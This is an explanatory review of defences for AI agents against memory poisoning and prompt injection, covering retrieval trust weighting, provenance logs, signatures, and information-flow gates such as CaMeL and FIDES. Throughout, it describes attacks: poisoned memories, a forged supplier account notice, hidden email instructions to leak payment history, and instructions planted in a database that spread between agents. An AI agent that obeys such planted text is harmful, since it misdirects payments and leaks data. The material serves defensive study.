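A-MemGuard, a research system, compares memories with each other. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A-MemGuard* that a poisoned entry often looks harmless on its own, and that the harm becomes apparent only when the agent applies the entry to a particular request. They cite an earlier benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

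Their system retrieves several memories (four in the main tests) and has the model reason about the request separately with each one. It reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them, then measures how far each chain diverges from the others. If a chain diverges by more than a set threshold, the system drops the memory behind it and stores the chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system checks the agent's plan against the stored lessons and makes the agent reconsider if the plan resembles one.

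According to its abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That is true of the retrieval stage on a health-records agent, where AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack, fell from 100% success to about 2% or less. At the end of the task, the attack still succeeded 36% of the time in two of the four combinations of model and retrieval method, and 13% and 6% in the other two. Success for MINJA, the attack that works by asking questions, fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B.

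Retrieving more memories greatly reduced attack success. In one health-records setting, end-to-end attack success was 42% with two memories and 4% with eight, probably because a single poisoned entry stands out more in a larger group. Retrieving more memories also requires more model computation per request. Accuracy on ordinary health-records questions dropped in two settings, from 83.0% to 71.3% and from 48.9% to 39.2%, and barely changed in the other two. Accuracy on general questions rose in three of four settings.

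Other groups have tested A-MemGuard or something like it, usually to show that their own defence is better. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard cut attack success on MPBench from 26.7% to 13.1%, but also cut accuracy on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with no attacker, from 50.2% to 38.1%. *SMSR* reports that a check modelled on A-MemGuard let through fewer attacks (3.8%) than its own method (8.0%), which does have a formal guarantee.

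The SMSR version instead compared the answer the model gave using its memories with the answer it gave from general knowledge, and used the general-knowledge answer when the two disagreed. It did well because the questions concerned a fictional company's policies, which no model could know, so the check always flagged the attacker's answer. A check like this would presumably also flag many true company facts, such as a supplier's bank account, that a model can't know without its memory.

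Comparing memories also depends on most of them being genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. In the supplier case, the store may have nothing to compare the false notice with. If the memory system deleted the true account number when the notice arrived, the remaining notes about payment terms and August closures neither support nor contradict the new number. The false notice might stand out from those notes, but a true one would too.

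*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on five long LoCoMo conversations to measure their side effects when nobody attacks. A list of eight suspicious phrase patterns flagged nothing. A rule against text that didn't come from the user also flagged nothing, because the data contained no record of origin. A model that screened each turn before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. Another model judged each retrieved memory and withheld 2.2% of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik settling the four doubtful cases, and they found good reason to withhold only two.

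Despite this, none of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. All four together added 4.5% to the agent's token use. Bhowmik suggests that the read-time model made mistakes because it saw a short extract without the question or the conversation it came from. Withholding a memory by mistake rarely changed an answer in these conversations, but a payments agent that loses the true account number has no other memory to fall back on.

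### Plain false statements

Most of the attacks in these tests contain something a detector can find, such as a command or an odd chain of reasoning. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the effect of ordinary false sentences. Karunanidhi works at Quantify Labs and builds Aegis, the open-source memory layer he tested.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its evidence somewhere in roughly fifty chat sessions. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory and retrieved 15 for each question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered using only those. Without an attack, the model answered 86.0% of all 500 questions correctly, and 85.0% of the 120 that Karunanidhi picked at random for the poisoning test.

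For each of the 120 questions, a small model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it in the question's wording. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The model wrote the exchanges in a single pass, without adding hidden commands or searching for more effective phrasing. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the collection.

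Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A false memory ranked first for every question. False memories filled 20% of the retrieved places, or three out of 15, so on average the search returned all three false memories written for each question.

Aegis screens every memory before storing it, using format checks, a detector for passwords and personal data, rules for prompt injection, and a language-model classifier. It refused none of the 360 false memories, although it caught 83.2% of the attacks in a benchmark of injections hidden in tool results. With the classifier, its false-alarm rate on harmless text full of suspicious words was 3.5%, far below the 42.8% of two other detectors in the comparison. Karunanidhi's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a 1.5% false-alarm rate, but that rate comes from the version without the classifier, which caught 62.0% of the attacks.

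Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone wouldn't help, because "You have 15 playlists" reads the same whether it is true or false, and a filter would need the correct number to tell the difference. The argument is convincing for plain facts like this one, but the result of exactly zero is probably an extreme case, since the best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught some attacks that read like normal content.

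The argument also doesn't cover checks that use information beyond the text. Aegis's store contained the true number of playlists, so a contradiction check like Forcepoint's might have detected the conflict. It might also have raised many false alarms, because people's circumstances change. LongMemEval has 78 questions that test whether a system keeps up with updated facts, and a check that held every contradiction for confirmation would hold those updates too.

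Karunanidhi measures the damage by the share of the memory's normal value that remains under attack, here 0.300 divided by 0.850, or 35%. This is a form of utility under attack, the share of legitimate work a system still does while being attacked. Attack success rate would count only the questions on which the agent gave the attacker's answer. It would miss those on which the agent became confused and gave up, as well as any harm a defence does when there is no attack, so a memory that returned nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

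### One weight, two failures

If screening can't recognise a false statement, the ranking has to keep it out. Aegis gives each memory a trust value based on the channel it arrived through: 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool outputs, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and higher values for system settings. It then ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + terms for age, past usefulness and origin data

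Suppose an untrusted memory and one from the user's conversations are equal on the last group of terms. The trusted one has a fixed lead of 0.7 × *w*ₜ. The untrusted one can overcome it only if it is more similar to the question by more than

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

Karunanidhi shipped Aegis with *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15, which puts the margin at 0.175. The false memories echoed the question's wording and were on average 0.32 more similar to it than the genuine evidence, well above the margin. Accuracy was 0.317 with trust-weighted ranking and 0.300 without it, a difference of two correct answers. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80). Karunanidhi admits that he chose the weight by intuition and could have seen the problem from the formula.

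He then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 0.475. But a trusted memory now has a fixed lead of 0.245, more than half of the 0.45 that similarity can contribute. A trusted memory with a similarity of only about 0.46 therefore outscores an untrusted one that matches the question perfectly. If the store contains fifteen trusted memories with at least that similarity, no untrusted memory can reach the prompt, however relevant it is.

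Karunanidhi ran two further tests on the same 120 questions to see how this affects honest content from outside. In the first, he marked a fifth of the ordinary exchanges as untrusted, choosing only exchanges that didn't contain an answer, and then added the poison. Harmless material now made up about 94% of the untrusted memories, so the label no longer singled out the false ones. In the second, he marked the exchanges that contained the answers as untrusted and added no poison.

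| Test | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with *w*ₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is the only untrusted content | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Poison plus harmless untrusted content | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| True answers arrive as untrusted content, no poison | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

As Karunanidhi acknowledges, the rise to 0.7000 overstates how well the defence works, because the ranking also removed a lot of harmless material that could only distract the model. In the last test, the ranking removed all the evidence for each of the 120 questions, and correct answers fell from 103 to 5. The agent mostly said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer but doesn't help anyone who needed the information.

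The higher weight removed honest outside evidence more thoroughly than it removed false memories. In the original test, false memories still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places at that weight, presumably because they were written to match the question closely.

The supplier case shows both failures. The false notice had a similarity of 0.82. Suppose last year's true entry, which the firm recorded itself, has a similarity of 0.50. At the shipped weights, the false notice scores 0.492 and the true entry 0.405, so the agent sees the false number first. At the higher weight, the true entry ranks first, scoring 0.470 to the false notice's 0.369.

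But if the memory system has already deleted the true entry, the false notice only has to outscore the note about August closures. That note has a similarity of 0.21 and scores 0.340, so the false number still takes the second of the two places in the prompt. If the firm's agent took the true number from the supplier's invoice, that number has the same low trust value as the false one, because both came from outside channels.

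Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because the similarity an attacker can gain is about as large as the normal spread of similarity in the store. He tested only two settings, though, and one in between might exclude less of the honest content. It would probably also let in more false memories, since some got through even at the higher weight. Karunanidhi's attacker did not search for better wording, and one who did would presumably get more false memories through at any setting. The results come from one memory system, one encoder and one answering model. They are more credible because he published a negative result about his own product. The mixed-source tests cost $11.22 in model fees, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

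He proposes replacing the trust bonus with a limit on the share of the retrieved context that untrusted memories may fill. Some outside evidence would always get through, but poisoned memories could never fill the whole context. He has not built or tested this. A 20% cap would have made no difference in his main experiment, where the poison filled exactly that share. For the supplier payment, even one untrusted memory might be too many, since a single false account number could send the money to the wrong person.

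A cap would also need accurate labels. Karunanidhi assumes that an attacker cannot raise a memory's trust level, and says the tests don't establish this.

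## Recording where an agent's data came from

A rule that favours trusted memories works only if each memory has the right trust level, even after somebody has tried to change it. A plain text file of notes can't guarantee that. The note about the supplier's new bank account was one line with no author or source, and a line typed by an employee would have looked the same. A provenance record stored with each memory keeps its author and source.

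### The record for one memory

A record for the supplier note might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Writer | Payments agent, working for the purchasing department |
| Channel | Web page, fetched with the browsing tool |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Hash of the source | Fingerprint of the page's text as the agent received it |
| Parent items | The fetched page and the employee's request |
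| Operation | Summary by the model |
| Trust level | Untrusted; no person has confirmed it |

Wang and colleagues recommend similar fields in their survey of evidence tracing, plus a confidence level and a history of updates. They also want memory systems to separate raw observations from facts that a model extracted, inferred or revised.

The harness can fill in most of the fields without asking the model, but the parent items are harder. It can list everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the note, though after a long session that may include dozens of documents, most of which probably had no effect. Asking the model which ones it used gives a shorter but less reliable list. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link in a record as observed by the software, inferred later, or declared by the agent. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage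 it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. The long list is safer for security because it is less likely to omit a hostile parent item.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the PROV data model, a general vocabulary for such records, in 2013. It describes entities (such as a document), activities (such as writing a summary) and agents, which in PROV means the people or programs responsible. Links record that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another. In the supplier case, the summarising used the web page and generated the note, and the payments agent was responsible. PROV has no link for one item supporting or contradicting another, so Wang and colleagues add both. PROV is also only a vocabulary, so it doesn't prevent someone from writing a false record.

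### Hashes, signatures and an append-only log

The hash in the record is a SHA-256 fingerprint, the same kind that Agent Memory Guard uses for protected entries. It has a fixed length however long the text is, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. If the firm keeps a copy of the web page, the hash shows whether the copy matches what the agent read. But a hash stored beside a record gives little protection against someone who can edit the store, because they can change the record and compute a new hash.

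A digital signature makes it harder to alter a record undetected. The harness hashes the whole record, including the channel, time and parents, and signs the hash with the writer's private key. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check whether the signature fits the record. An editor without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered version.

The firm is still exposed to the operator of the machine where the agent runs, who may be able to copy the private key because it is often stored there. Even without the key, the operator could delete a record or restore an outdated one whose signature is still valid.

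An append-only log can expose these changes. In a Merkle log, the system hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root. Suppose the firm's log holds four records: the supplier's payment terms, its true account number, the August closure and a routine for matching invoices. Every night, the firm copies the root to a computer that the cloud operator can't reach.

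An employee of the cloud company then copies the signing key, changes the account number in record 2, signs the new version and recomputes all the hashes. The hashes below are made up and have four characters, while a SHA-256 hash normally has 64.

| Value | Computed from | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Record 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| L2 | Record 2 | a940 | 5d07 |
| L3 | Record 3 | 13f8 | 13f8 |
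| L4 | Record 4 | e62b | e62b |
| A | L1 and L2 | 90c4 | 2be1 |
| B | L3 and L4 | 4f7a | 4f7a |
| Root | A and B | d815 | 68f3 |

Every signature in the altered store is valid, and the hashes are all consistent. But the root is now 68f3, and the firm's copy of it is d815. If the firm also kept the intermediate hashes, it can find the altered record by working down from the root. B matches and A doesn't, and below A, L1 matches and L2 doesn't. Each step halves the search, so a log of a million records takes about twenty steps. The firm then needs a backup to recover the true number.

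The firm can also check that the operator has only added records to the log. When records 5 to 8 arrive, the operator hashes them into a value C, and the new root is the hash of the old root d815 and C. The firm asks for C, hashes its own copy of the old root with it, and compares the result with the new root.

The log doesn't protect a record that the operator alters before the firm next copies the root. If the operator keeps the only copy of the root, an outsider has nothing to compare the log with. Wang and colleagues note that a log its operator could edit is good enough for debugging, when the same people write and read it, but not for an audit by somebody else. They also see a conflict between auditing and privacy, because deleting sensitive material may remove what an auditor needs to check. The firm can delete a record's text and keep its hash, which leaves the log intact, but an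 auditor can't review the deleted text.

### What a valid signature doesn't show

None of this would have stopped the payment to the false account. The agent did read the notice, so the harness would have signed an accurate record of that, and the log would have preserved the false number just as it would the true one.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact record. It doesn't show that the content is true or that the note was derived from the listed parents alone, because both are just statements by the signer. If faulty software left the web page off the list, the signature would still be valid.

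The record would still have been useful. Its channel field would have marked the note as coming from a web page, and a rule could have kept such notes from being used for payments. After the fraud, the firm could have searched for every memory with that page among its parents, including summaries that would remain after deleting only the original note.

### Tool servers and relays

When the payments agent uses an outside look-up service, the harness needs to know that the answer came from that service. On a direct connection, TLS (the encryption behind "https") provides this by checking the server's certificate. But many agents reach their model through a relay, a go-between that forwards requests, to save money or get around regional limits. The relay decrypts and re-encrypts each message, so it can change the message on the way. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues,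 2026) cites a study of 428 relays on public sale, in which nine inserted code into responses and 17 accessed planted credentials.

Luo and colleagues propose that the model provider sign the parts of a response that the agent will execute, such as a tool call and its arguments. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. Signing the whole response would fail because honest relays reformat messages. The program also records which routes should carry signatures, so a relay can't get past the check by removing them. In the researchers' own test on one widely used relay, the scheme rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. But it needs the cooperation of providers, which Luo and colleagues say currently attach no such signatures.

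Several proposals would add similar protection to tool connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) describes AttestMCP, in which each message carries the server's identity, the time, a random number used only once, and an authentication code. The receiver rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or that reuse a random number. The code is an HMAC, which both sides compute with the same secret key. The agent can use it to verify that the server sent the message, but can't prove this to an auditor, because the agent could have produced the same code itself. A public-key signature would suit a provenance record better.

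*SMCP* (2026) would attach identity and security information to every tool call and response. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) checks a server's clearance before the agent may use it, limits which of the server's tools the agent can call, and keeps an audit log in which hashes link each entry to earlier ones. Its developers say it already runs in production. Under any of these schemes, an intruder who controls the look-up service could still send the false account number with valid credentials.

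Many MCP servers lack even basic access control. The security company Censys counted 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026 in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, and notes that the protocol does not require authentication by default. Wiz, another security company, reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 70% of the exposed servers it found list all their tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% return real data when someone calls a tool.

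The two companies disagree on how up to date the servers are. Censys found that 89.4% used the March 2025 protocol version, which added authentication, while Wiz found that nearly all still used the previous version. Client and server negotiate the version, so the scanning methods may explain the difference. Both companies sell security products, and academic work is recent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* as a first attempt.

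These counts cover whether servers check their callers, which is separate from whether an agent can check a server. Caller checks still affect provenance, because if strangers can write to the database behind a tool, a genuine answer from that tool may contain text they wrote.

### Content credentials

The best-known scheme for published material comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, cryptographically bound to the file. Publishers choose whether to add a manifest, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it, so an agent can infer very little from its absence.

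A valid manifest has the same limits as a signed memory record. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), it shows which key signed the statements and that they are unchanged, but not that they are true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a manifest can't reveal unrecorded edits, and suggests pairing manifests with watermarks, which hold less information but can survive copying and point back to a fuller record.

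Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard fails to meet even its own security goals. They could replace the trusted timestamp on an image without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Someone also used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

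Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Their findings also apply to memory records. A memory system should sign the time together with the content, check for revoked keys, and plan for records that are kept after their signing certificates expire.

Very few images on the web carry these credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, regularly checks images on websites, many of them news sites. By 1 July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* showed a manifest on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, and 13 of the 15 were valid. The sample is small and isn't representative of the whole web, but the share is so low that an agent that refused unsigned images would refuse nearly all images. The supplier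 notice was a line of text, and text presumably carries such credentials even less often.

Technical support has spread faster than use. PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) reports that the network company Cloudflare built content credentials into its global network in February 2025, which lets its customers preserve credentials but doesn't create any. Platforms also have to read the labels they receive. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images carried a simpler metadata tag, not a C2PA manifest.

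No comparable public count seems to exist for data inside companies. Many company databases log who changed an entry, but these logs are usually unsigned, and an agent that queries the database normally receives only the value.

### Government guidance and industry requests

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. Its intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can secretly manipulate the data.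 It also advises organisations to check hashes when they store or move data, to sign the original version, and to have whoever changes it sign the revision.

The advice is mainly about training data and doesn't transfer neatly to agent memory. An agent's model constantly rewrites its notes, so the harness would have to sign the changes on the model's behalf, with no person vouching for them. The agencies also concede that a ledger may need to have old material removed, and that content credentials can't show whether something is true.

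They are least confident about data crawled from the web, which is close to what a browsing agent reads. Crawled data has no trusted original to hash and no curator to spot hostile edits. The guidance suggests trusting a claim only when it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it. Under the first rule, the payments agent would have rejected the false notice if it appeared on a single page, but it would also reject genuine news from a small supplier that posts only on its own website.

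In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected comments on securing AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive filings, four of which treat provenance as a security matter. The audience-measurement company Nielsen asked for provenance metadata and "Data Nutrition Labels". Cloudflare asked for cryptographic proof of permissions and provenance. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, asked for signed metadata, and HAI.AI proposed its own standard for signed messages between agents.

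Some of these organisations would benefit if NIST adopted their approach. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn more generally that a firm gains a lasting advantage when its design becomes the standard, even if the standard is voluntary. Their list of the most repeated concrete requests includes agent identities, minimal access rights and a fixed layer of rules outside the model, but not provenance.

### What existing memory systems record

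Wang and colleagues compared seven memory systems, including Mem0, Generative Agents and MemGPT, which moves information between short-term and long-term storage. All seven at least partly support writing and retrieving memories, but none fully supports handling conflicts between memories or checking a memory against the evidence for it. With such a system, the firm might see when the agent saved the supplier note, but it would have no dependable way to learn that the note contradicted an earlier entry or was based on one web page.

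The only systems in the comparison that did better on these two points come from security research and monitor an agent from outside. They trace what influences the agent during a run but don't keep a history of each memory. Wang and colleagues say the traces don't last beyond the session that produced them, so they would be gone by the time the second employee asked for the payment three weeks later.

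Protection of the records is even weaker. The descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems in the survey mention no signatures, tamper-evident logs or hardware attestation. Benchmarks give developers little reason to add these protections, because neither of the two memory benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests whether a system can trace a memory to its source.

The survey covers 71 works found by following citations, and no second rater independently rated the systems. The ratings are based on published descriptions, so a commercial product may record more than its documentation mentions.

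## Letting the source decide what data may do

A provenance record can mark the note about the supplier's new account as web text, but the payment still goes ahead unless the system acts on that mark. Information-flow control does this with rules that carry labels along with data and limit what labelled data may influence or where it may go. An action gate, a check outside the model, applies the rules before each consequential tool call and allows or refuses the call.

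Supporters of this approach assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or screening its input with a classifier, makes this happen less often, but an attacker who can publish many pages needs only one that works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat a combination of two training-based defences every time, and beat 12 other defences about as easily.

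Better wording doesn't help an attacker get past a gate that checks only labels. The harness labels text by the channel it arrived through, so a web page is labeled as a web page even if it claims to come from the firm's finance director.

Labels also avoid the trade-off in Karunanidhi's trust scores, which exclude honest outside memories along with false ones. With a gate, the agent can still read the supplier note and mention it to an employee, but it can't pay anyone based on it.

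### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Information-flow control dates from the 1970s. In 1976, Dorothy Denning described a model in which security labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning's model suits secrets, which must not flow to people without clearance. Kenneth Biba's integrity rule, from the same decade, applies similar reasoning to reliability. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adapts Biba's rule to agent memory, so that low-integrity inputs may not raise an item's trust.

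Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value one label for integrity and one for confidentiality. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value. When a new value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

integrity(*z*) = integrity(*x*) ⊔ integrity(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U

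readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. A model's answer gets the join of the labels on everything in its prompt, so an untrusted document makes the answer untrusted even if it had no effect on what the model wrote.

The gate then allows a consequential action only if both the decision to act and the arguments that matter are trusted. It allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

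### The supplier payment and the payment history

In the supplier case, the labels would develop like this:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Request to update the supplier's records | Trusted | Staff |
| Web page with the false notice | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The agent's note, derived from both | Untrusted | Staff |
| Request, three weeks later, to pay the invoice | Trusted | Staff |
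| Prompt containing that request and the note | Untrusted | Staff |
| The model's request to pay the new account | Untrusted | Staff |

The gate blocks the payment however confidently the agent's summary stated the false number, because the gate never reads the summary. This depends on the note keeping its label for three weeks, but Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that FIDES, the labelling system from Costa's group, does not carry labels over when an agent saves text it has derived from other text.

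The gate would also block a legitimate payment. If the firm's ledger still holds the true account number and the agent retrieves both that number and the false note, the model might choose the right account. Its request would still be untrusted, because the model had read untrusted text before choosing. Under this rule, an agent that reads anything from outside soon loses the ability to act.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the firm also needs a way to approve a new number. Louck's design allows a payment based on an untrusted value only if at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and the bank, confirm the value, or if a user authorises that exact payment. Web pages that repeat the new account number don't count as confirmation, even if several of them agree. The user's authorisation works once and covers the tool, the payee and the amount, so changing the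 payee afterwards makes it void.

The reader sets protect secrets in a similar way. Suppose the supplier sends an email with a hidden sentence asking the agent to reply with the firm's payment history for the year. The agent follows the instruction, fetches the history and drafts a reply. Finance and purchasing may read the history, while purchasing and the supplier may read the email. The draft derives from both, so only purchasing may read it, and the gate refuses to send it to the supplier. If the agent had only confirmed a delivery date from the supplier's own email, the gate would have allowed the reply because the supplier may read that email.

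A finance employee may have a good reason to send the supplier that history. For emails and chat messages, Costa and colleagues therefore allow the call if the recipients are permitted readers or the decision to send came from a trusted context. An attacker can't easily use the second condition, because the context becomes untrusted once the agent reads the attacker's text. Their rules also treat a message containing an untrusted link as a possible leak, since opening the link could send data out over the web.

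### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Google DeepMind's 2025 system CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) uses two models, an arrangement the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. One model plans and never sees untrusted data. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted data but has no tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL runs a task. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it and stores the answer as a variable. Each variable carries tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter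 runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the call and the tags on its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

To pay the supplier's invoice, the program might fetch it, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up the account in the ledger and make the payment. Text in the invoice can't add another payment, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the invoice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planning model wrote.

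The separation doesn't protect the values. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. A hostile post in the channel could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Every step would be correct, but the message would go to the wrong person. Only a policy on the recipient's tags can stop this. The same applies to the supplier payment if the program takes the account number from the web notice or a forged invoice.

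CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request and the outputs of some tools are trustworthy. It also depends on the kind of program the planner writes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, notes that the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model cannot control which steps run. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report a case where this condition failed. Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of its tools, which effectively gave control to whoever wrote the file. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies switched off.

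Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the flag stays unchanged, so CaMeL does not mark it as secret. The program can then reveal that the balance is high by sending an email if the flag still reads "rich". An attacker who controls only a web page would probably struggle to get the planner to write such a program, but the example shows that a label can be wrong even when the system follows its own rules.

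Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical gap. They connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send notifications, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request, and its planner added the extra email.

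The fix passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. In an AgentDojo-based test with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The gap exists, but the attacks in that test rarely exploited it.

### FIDES: hide the text, reveal as little as possible

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the planner is a model that works step by step, as in an ordinary agent loop, rather than writing the whole plan in advance. The harness tracks the label on the planner's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

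Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The planner calls the email tool and gets back variable names in place of the email text. It has a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether there is a meeting request, then reads the answer. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model put the meeting details into a second variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner receives only one bit from the emails, so an attacker has almost no room to give it an instruction.

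Even that one bit is untrusted under the basic rule. Costa and colleagues therefore add the value's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer and refuse untrusted free text. They left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few tasks needed it. A planner that has to read an untrusted document can do so, but its context becomes untrusted and the gate restricts what it can do afterwards.

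FIDES assumes that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the labels are right. It blocks direct flows of secret data, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because blocking indirect flows would forbid too much useful work.

The general rule in the FIDES paper requires both the decision to pay and the arguments, such as the account number, to be trusted, which would block a payment to the false account. In the benchmark tests, however, the policy for sending money checked only the decision. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent passes along the account number from the web notice in a variable. The planner hasn't read the notice, so its decision is trusted, and the benchmark policy would let the payment through.

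### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. A security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instruction in data the agent's tools return.

Costa and colleagues tested one attack method, with GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, it never succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection because the policy had either blocked the call or been designed to allow the action.

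The design of the test partly explains why no attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A firm would have to label its data without that knowledge. The result also covers only one attack method, though better-worded attacks shouldn't do any better, because the gate ignores wording.

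The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack when the model was o1, a stronger reasoning model.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 16% more tasks than the ordinary planner when both run under the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, 23 percentage points lower than the 84% completed by the ordinary planner without checks. With GPT-4o, the loss was 34 points. A stronger model uses the variables more skilfully, which reduces the loss.

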